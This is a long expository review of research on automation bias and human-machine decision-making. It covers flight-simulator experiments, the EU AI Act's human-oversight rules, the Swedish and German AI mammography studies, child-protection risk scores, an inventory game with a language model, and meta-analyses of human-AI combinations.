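Explanations can lead people to accept more of a machine's recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong, according to a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that Shi and colleagues cite. A language model can give a fluent reason for a false answer as easily as for a true one. Evidence that people can check may work better. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

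Displaying the machine's confidence is not a reliable remedy either. CheXpert gave radiologists a probability for every condition, and its predictions misled them most when it was unsure. The Gemini tool also showed its confidence in each part of the answer, and people still caught far fewer errors with it than without it. Even a perfectly understood display would not help with errors that the machine makes confidently. (Pooled results on explanations and confidence come later.)

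Skitka tested training and warnings in a second flight experiment with 144 students. All of them had the aid, which again gave six wrong directions, and each received one of three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

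Only the students who learned about the two kinds of error made clearly fewer errors of commission, and they still followed 43% of the wrong directions. No form of training reduced errors of omission. A likely reason is that a wrong direction appears on the screen and can remind people of their training, while nothing appears when the aid misses an event.

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every direction, but it made no difference. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, even though both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments.

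Stronger warnings have not worked much better. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. This is a reason to doubt the effectiveness of written warnings such as the one Wisconsin's courts adopted after *Loomis*.

Making people answer before they see the machine's output should give them an opinion to defend, but it does not guarantee that they will stay independent. Shi and colleagues mention this approach as promising, citing research by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms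 and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

People may also try less hard on a first answer if they can change it later, as doctors in the kidney trial seem to have done. In Everett's trial, answering first brought no clear advantage. Recording first answers is still useful, because the hospital can then see what its doctors would have decided without the machine and whether their changes are improvements.

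Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability makes people check automation more, using professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance did not significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may be because feeling accountable made them more careful, or because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals on their instruments that had not been there, so an organisation cannot find out whether people checked the machine just by asking them.

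The payments in the film quiz had a clearer effect, perhaps because participants knew exactly what each mistake would cost. But the payments recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost when the AI was available.

### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many laws allow a machine to take part in important decisions only if a person oversees it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act is the best-known example. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system.

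Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The flight experiments suggest that this could help somewhat, since students who learned about automation bias followed a third fewer wrong directions than those with ordinary training. But awareness did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Article 14 also does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

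For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The pairs of students in the flight experiment did no better than students working alone, but they shared a screen and a task. Two people who check without seeing each other's answers may do better, but if both see the machine's answer first, they may make the same mistake.

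These rules do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The amending law also requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

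*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital or agency decides how many cases each person must review in an hour.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green found that such policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but rarely cite evidence that they can. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

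He argues that this creates a second problem. Requiring human oversight makes it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because everyone can assume somebody will catch its errors. When nobody does, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker or judge who signed the decision.

Most of the experiments described here support the first part of Green's argument, but the word "reliably" in it matters because some people do correct machines well. The very experienced readers of brain scans were not misled by false aneurysms, and about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm. A law that requires oversight by whoever holds the job does not ensure that the overseer will be this capable.

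Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not propose removing the person and letting the algorithm decide.

Evidence on whether the machine improves decisions can conflict with evidence on whether people can oversee it. The aid in the flight simulator improved the students' overall performance, but they followed most of its wrong instructions. An agency with a similar tool would have to decide whether fewer mistakes overall are worth having if its staff would have avoided the remaining ones on their own.

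## Studies in which people and machine together did better

Breast-cancer screening has produced some of the largest studies in which people did better with AI than without it. In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer and radiologists are in short supply. AI could help these programmes find more cancers or reduce the number of readings.

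### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with AI (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, an AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

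Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that, in early analyses, this arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. Radiologists called back slightly more women for further tests (2.2% compared with 2.0%), according to interim figures in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025).

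Some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

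Headlines described a 12% cut in interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, but these comparisons are based on even fewer cases.

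Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher than the 73.8% with double reading. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Sensitivity can rise even if all the extra cancers found are harmless. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women and misses 1.76, its sensitivity is 74%. If it finds 6.4 and still misses 1.76, its sensitivity is 78%.

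### Alerts in the German programme

Eisemann and colleagues studied a different AI in PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, the software displayed an alert with the suspicious area and a prompt to reconsider. In the mammography experiment with false ratings, by contrast, radiologists saw the suggestion from the start.

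After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 6% to 31%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

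PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Recall rates were similar only after this adjustment. In the raw data, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the other group had 38.4. Several checks supported the method, but they cannot replace randomisation. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

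About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance. PRAIM does not yet have results on interval cancers, which would help show whether the extra diagnoses were useful.

### Augmentation and savings, but no test of synergy

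MASAI and PRAIM both compare AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading, so they show augmentation, meaning that radiologists did better with AI than without it. MASAI's evidence is stronger because the trial was randomised. In MASAI, AI also reduced radiologists' work, since one radiologist with AI replaced two for most women. Neither study shows synergy, in which the combination outperforms both radiologists alone and AI alone, because no woman's result came from the AI alone.

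AI alone might rival people and AI working together. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%). The result does not show that AI alone would beat the arrangements in Sweden or Germany, because those used different AI systems and one reader is a weaker baseline than two.

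PRAIM's data also suggest that a programme could delegate more to the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the control group. This would have meant missing the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations but avoiding 1,905 recalls. Nobody has yet counted the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

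### A risk score for child-protection reports in Colorado

Child-protection agencies in the United States must respond to about four million calls a year. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which new reports to investigate. They rely on the caller's account and the family's records, often have only minutes per case, and send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

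In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a risk score improves these decisions. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%. The formula uses several hundred facts, mostly about the family's earlier contact with child protection, and leaves out the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of these facts.

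The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could see the score after hearing the new report. Workers did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
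|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.)

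All six measures improved, but no single improvement was statistically significant. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but had not planned to combine them this way. They found no clear change in later reports to the agency or in foster-care placements, although the trial was too small to detect most effects on placements. The result is promising evidence of augmentation, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

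### How the workers' choices changed

The score changed which children teams investigated within each range of scores. It did not lead them to investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. When the score was available, the children whom teams decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits of these kinds, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

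A risk score could help even if workers don't always follow it, possibly because a high score does not mean that an investigation will help. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might achieve little. Bail judges face the same problem, because a person's risk does not show how much a decision would change it.

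Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to think about the new report. Notes from teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. The improvement was also concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's past.

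Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the two rates were similar when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so this result needs confirmation in a larger group.

### A simulation of the score alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the control group, in which workers had decided without the score, and divided the children into four groups:

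| Workers' decision | Rule's decision | Outcome used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What happened |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | What happened |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | What happened, assuming the child would have done no worse without the visit |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | What happened, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

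The assumption in the third row, that the rule never harms a child by skipping a visit, favours the rule. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits. At realistic values, children did better when workers had the score than under this best case for the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the score together outperformed either alone. The trial supports the claim that they outperformed workers alone, since it compared workers with and without the score. It is plausible that they also outperformed the score alone, because the real rule would probably have done worse than its best case. But the simulation found no clear difference, so it does not establish this.

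The researchers also asked whether a county should require teams to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above when teams could see it. Compulsory investigation might therefore have helped teams without the score, but it would have added much less for teams that had it.

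### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how child-protection workers respond when a score is wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar 20-point scoring tool in August 2016. The county later found a software fault that had entered zeros for some facts about families. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were much too low or too high. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

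Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The tool also flagged some high-risk calls, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of flagged calls overall, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Below the top range, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated.

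Students in the flight simulator often missed events that the computer aid failed to announce, whereas these workers often acted on serious cases that the tool underrated. The workers could still hear the call and consult the correct records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but they could not test either explanation. The results also don't show that workers noticed the errors, because a worker who gave the score little weight and relied on the records would also have investigated more of the families whose true scores were high.

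The study compares decisions made under correct and incorrect scores, and shows that workers in a real agency overrode the tool in some cases where its score was wrong. It does not measure whether children did better than they would have with workers alone or with the tool alone, so it tests neither augmentation nor synergy.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. An error that produces an extreme score may therefore have more influence than one that moves a family's score from 9 to 12.

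### Ordering stock with a language model

The clearest case of synergy among these studies comes from a classroom game. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 69 participants to decide how many units of a shop product to order in each period. Orders could take several periods to arrive, and some never arrived. Players lost sales when they ran out of stock and paid to store unsold units.

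The researchers measured performance as a share of an almost unattainable ideal:

score = (profit from sales − storage costs) / profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over

For example, suppose customers want 100 units and each sale earns $4. A player who sells 80 units and spends $60 on storage scores (320 − 60) / 400, or 0.65. A player who loses money overall scores zero.

In every period, a standard formula estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order to reach a target level of stock. In some versions of the game, a language model also saw this recommendation and could change it. Each participant was assigned three products based on real sales data from the clothing company H&M, with a different arrangement for each product.

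| Who made the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations | 0.534 |

The last arrangement counts as synergy because it beat both the person alone and the language model alone. In the researchers' formal test, which treats the three products separately and then averages them, the better baseline is 0.484. The gain is therefore about 0.05, or 10%, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

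The "human alone" in this comparison already had the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies work this way. The experiment therefore shows what a person and a language model add to each other when both have the formula, but not how well people would have done without any help.

### Whether individual players gained

A group's average can show synergy even if no individual does. Suppose half the players in a class would score 0.40 alone and the other half 0.60, while the model scores 0.50. If the weaker players copy the model and the stronger ones ignore it, the class averages 0.55. That is higher than the 0.50 that the class and the model each average alone, but no player has beaten both the model's score and their own solo score.

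To test for this, Baek and colleagues would ideally have seen the same person play the same game with and without the model. Nobody did, since a player who repeats a game already knows the demand. They instead proved a lower limit on the share of people who gain:

share who gain ≥ largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

F_a(t) is the share of people who would score t or less if each were given the better of their own result and the model's. F_b(t) is the share who score t or less when working with the model. If F_a(0.5) is 70% and F_b(0.5) is 40%, at least 30% of people must have scored higher working with the model than the better of the two separate results.

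The estimated limits for the three products were 60%, 30% and 36%. These figures may be too high, because each group had only about 20 people and random variation tends to enlarge the biggest gap between two small samples. The researchers also measured the average gain over the better of a person's own result and the model's, and only the first product showed a clear improvement on this measure. The evidence that the group as a whole benefited is much stronger than the evidence about how many individuals did.

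The players' orders suggest that the gain came from departing from the model's advice, often just after a jump in demand. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model advised, and as autumn approached they ordered more. In the game with lost orders, the formula counted missing deliveries as stock on its way, and the model sometimes failed to correct this. When that happened, players ordered more than the model recommended.

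A stronger model might detect these things itself, which would raise its score and leave less for people to add. The computer-only tests in the same study used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and much stronger ones now exist. The game was also voluntary and did not affect grades, so professional stock managers might behave differently.

### Possible explanations

The studies with gains differ in how they divided the work, what people knew and how soon they learned the results.

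| Study | Did people and machine divide the work? | Did people have information the machine lacked? | Did people get prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes, the AI's score set the number of readers | Not obviously | Mainly on women called back |
| PRAIM | Partly, through tags and alerts | Not obviously | Mainly on women called back |
| Colorado | Partly, the score summarised the past and the team judged the new report | Yes, the new report | Little |
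| Inventory game | No, both considered every order | No | Yes, after every order |

Dividing the work probably explains much of MASAI's saving, since most scans had only one reader. The reason radiologists found more cancers is less clear. The trial introduced the sorting and the marks on the images together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A trial could separate their effects by giving some radiologists the marks but keeping two readers for every scan. Dividing the work did not help in the inventory game, where a model placing orders with occasional human guidance scored no better than the model alone.

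A natural explanation for the Colorado result is that workers knew about the new allegation, which the score did not take into account. But the trial did not vary what workers knew, so it did not test this explanation. Extra information also does not guarantee a benefit. The clinical officers in Kenya could examine their patients, which the AI could not do, but their patients showed no clear improvement. Extra information is not always necessary either, because in the inventory game people and the model had the same facts and apparently made different mistakes in interpreting them.

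Feedback may have helped the inventory players, who could see after each period whether they had ordered too much or too little. The Colorado teams did not see the hospital records that the researchers used to judge their decisions, and the benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the sample, with no sign that the teams were learning. A version of the inventory game that hid the results until the end would show how much the feedback mattered, but Baek and colleagues did not test one.

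## What 106 experiments show when pooled

Each study described so far covers one task, one machine and one group of people, so a success such as the inventory game may not hold in other settings. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that make it larger or smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues did this in 2024 for experiments in which people worked with AI.

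### How the researchers chose the experiments

In July 2023, the researchers searched three databases for papers published since January 2020 whose abstracts mentioned people, AI, collaboration and experiments. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several arrangements or measured performance in more than one way, so the researchers had 370 results, or "effect sizes", to pool.

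To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone, and how well the two did together. This rule excludes many good studies. The Colorado child-protection trial and the Swedish mammography trial came out too late to be included, but they would have been excluded anyway because neither measured the machine alone. The rule also excludes tasks that a person and a machine can do only together.

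### Hedges' g

Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors, speed or quality. To compare them, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in terms of how much scores normally vary:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. If people with a machine get 70% of cases right, the baseline is 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The full formula for g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

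The same value of g can reflect different numbers of mistakes, depending on how much participants' scores vary. If the scores in this example had varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same five-point loss would have given a g of −1.

### The average result

On average, combinations of people and machines did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). In an experiment with a standard deviation of 10 points, these would be a loss of about two points and a gain of about six.

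Combinations also scored somewhat higher than the machine alone on average, by 0.30, although this could be due to chance. An invented example with two experiments shows how combinations can, on average, score higher than people alone and higher than machines alone, but lower than the better of the two in each experiment.

| | Human alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 60% | 80% | 75% |
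| Experiment B | 80% | 40% | 79% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 77% |

The combination has the highest average, but in each experiment either the human alone or the machine alone did better. An organisation that doesn't know which of them is better at its own task might reasonably prefer the combination, because relying on the machine alone in experiment B would have given very poor results.

### Where combinations did better and worse

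The table shows the average g for several groups of results.

| Group | Number of results | Compared with the better of the two | Compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
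| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

It mattered a great deal who was better alone. When the machine was better, involving a person made the result considerably worse than the machine's own. The people still gained a lot from the machine. When the person was better, the combination usually beat both. (In that row the two comparisons are really the same, since the human is the better of the two, and the figures differ only because of how the statistical model pools results. A separate analysis of those 121 results gave 0.39 for both.)

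In decision tasks, people chose between options or estimated a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, because there were only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, such as filling in standard text, which a machine can do while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, then the person had the final say.

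Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference, although much research had gone into them. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23.

The kind of information also mattered. When people worked from numbers, combinations did far worse than the better of human or machine alone (−1.08, from 24 results), but with images there was no clear loss or gain (0.07, from 164 results). This fits older research on formulas and experts, in which people were worst at combining facts already expressed as numbers.

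These comparisons are all between separate experiments that differed in many ways at once, so they can suggest but not prove what makes a combination succeed.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The researchers suggest that combining helps mainly when the person is better than the AI because that person also knows better when to trust it. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Their examples are the hotel reviews and bird images described at the beginning. People working with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks scored 69% on the reviews, where they were weaker than the AI on their own, and 90% on the birds, where they were stronger.

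The original experiment, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), suggests a more complicated explanation. Both AIs scored 73% because the researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves and made 22 of every 30 correct. These answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. The researchers told participants that the system was 90% accurate. About 25 people did each task under each condition.

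The 69% and 90% match the results of participants who, as well as the AI's answers, saw a warning on difficult items about how often the AI got items of that type wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better on either task than people without AI.

One of the bird warnings was about two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People could tell these woodpeckers apart unaided, but those who had the AI without the warning trusted it and did worse on them than people who had no AI. People who got the warning relied on their own judgement instead. The hotel warnings covered very short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks. These warnings didn't help people correct the AI, probably because people couldn't tell which reviews were fake. They helped mainly because people followed the AI more often on reviews without a warning.

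The participants in the bird experiment needed someone to tell them when to distrust the AI, and they also needed the skill to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

People who outperform an AI evidently don't always gain from its help. Cabrera and colleagues also tested a third task, classifying satellite images, in which people scored about 90% alone and had a larger lead over the AI than they did with birds. Neither the AI nor the warnings significantly improved their overall accuracy. They already noticed most of the AI's mistakes and had little room to improve.

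### How far the averages apply

The results varied widely. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation in how combinations compared with the better of the person and the machine alone, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. The variance Vaccaro and colleagues estimate implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the true effects, almost five times the average loss. The combination beat both the person and the machine in 140 (44%) of 315 results on accuracy in decision tasks. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital or court.

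The gain over people working alone is probably somewhat exaggerated. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers and journals prefer to publish successes. There was no sign of this in the comparison with the person or machine, whichever did better alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance:

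- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on it, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback.
- An AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and sent the rest to a person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
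- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

The first two achieved synergy and the third did not. The average for divided work was 0.22, but with only three experiments the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The result is encouraging for delegation but far too uncertain to show whether it works.

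### Experiments without feedback

The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers and recorded what people could learn during each experiment. All the experiments took place in laboratories or online. In a typical study, participants attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which of their answers were right, so they had almost no way to discover when the machine was reliable.

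Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers. They supplied 98 of the 370 results.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

These figures again compare the combination with the better of the two. In the first row, the evidence for a difference is weak, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. In the second row, combinations with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the two, while those with both tended to do better. Berger and colleagues argue that people can use an explanation well only if they can find out how often answers with that kind of explanation are right. If so, explanations may have appeared to make no difference overall because they hurt in some experiments and helped in others.

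The idea that feedback helps is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 results from four studies, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have done better for another reason. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned to agree more with a better-performing AI, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when to do so.

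Even if feedback works in experiments, it may be hard to provide in practice. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or noisy. A bail judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant came back to court, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done. A radiologist could get better feedback if the hospital sent back biopsy results with the original reading and the AI's prediction.

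### Pooled studies of language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used systems that sort cases into categories, and all came out before mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The team reports that AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the studies, reading them and extracting the numbers. The agents examined 15,495 records and included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

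| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Again, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two alone. The comparison with the better of the two does not show that synergy has become rarer, because the confidence intervals overlap, and without a few unusual experiments the 2026 figure is −0.20. It also rests on much less evidence than the comparison with people alone. Papers did not have to measure the AI alone this time, and only 54 of 451 experiments did, so researchers are still mostly testing augmentation.

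Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone and with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. This may be because explanations lead people to accept more of an AI's answers, which would improve their scores if the AI is usually right. The researchers call these patterns exploratory because they tested many without correcting for the number of tests.

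AI agents did the review and may have misread some papers. A model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers. Its decisions matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers' own checks were equally small, so some errors probably remain. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

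Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among clinicians in a separate meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that measured both, clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### As machines get better

In the 2024 analysis, machines alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 results, or about two-thirds. As machines improve, they will overtake people at more tasks, which would move those tasks from the group where combining helped to the group where it hurt. If machines were better in 90% of results and the averages for the two groups stayed at 0.46 and −0.54, the overall average would fall from about −0.2 to −0.44.

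That calculation is only an illustration, because the group averages could change too. Between 2020 and 2023, the yearly average rose from −0.56 to 0.11 while AI was improving quickly, perhaps because researchers got better at designing experiments in which people had something to add. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also allows for the effect of design, concluding that where AI is already stronger at a decision task, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration to avoid this.

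Better machines should still help the people who use them. In both the 2024 and 2026 analyses, using a machine improved people's performance more when the machine alone outperformed the human alone. A hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor therefore has more reason to buy a better AI, even though the doctor becomes less likely to improve on the AI's own decisions.

One of the paper's reviewers predicted before publication that human-machine combinations would rarely beat the best machines on average, but did not think this would end collaboration. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the reviewer argues that people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare, serious errors, which barely affect an average score. The researchers agreed that such errors matter and proposed measures that weight each error by its severity.

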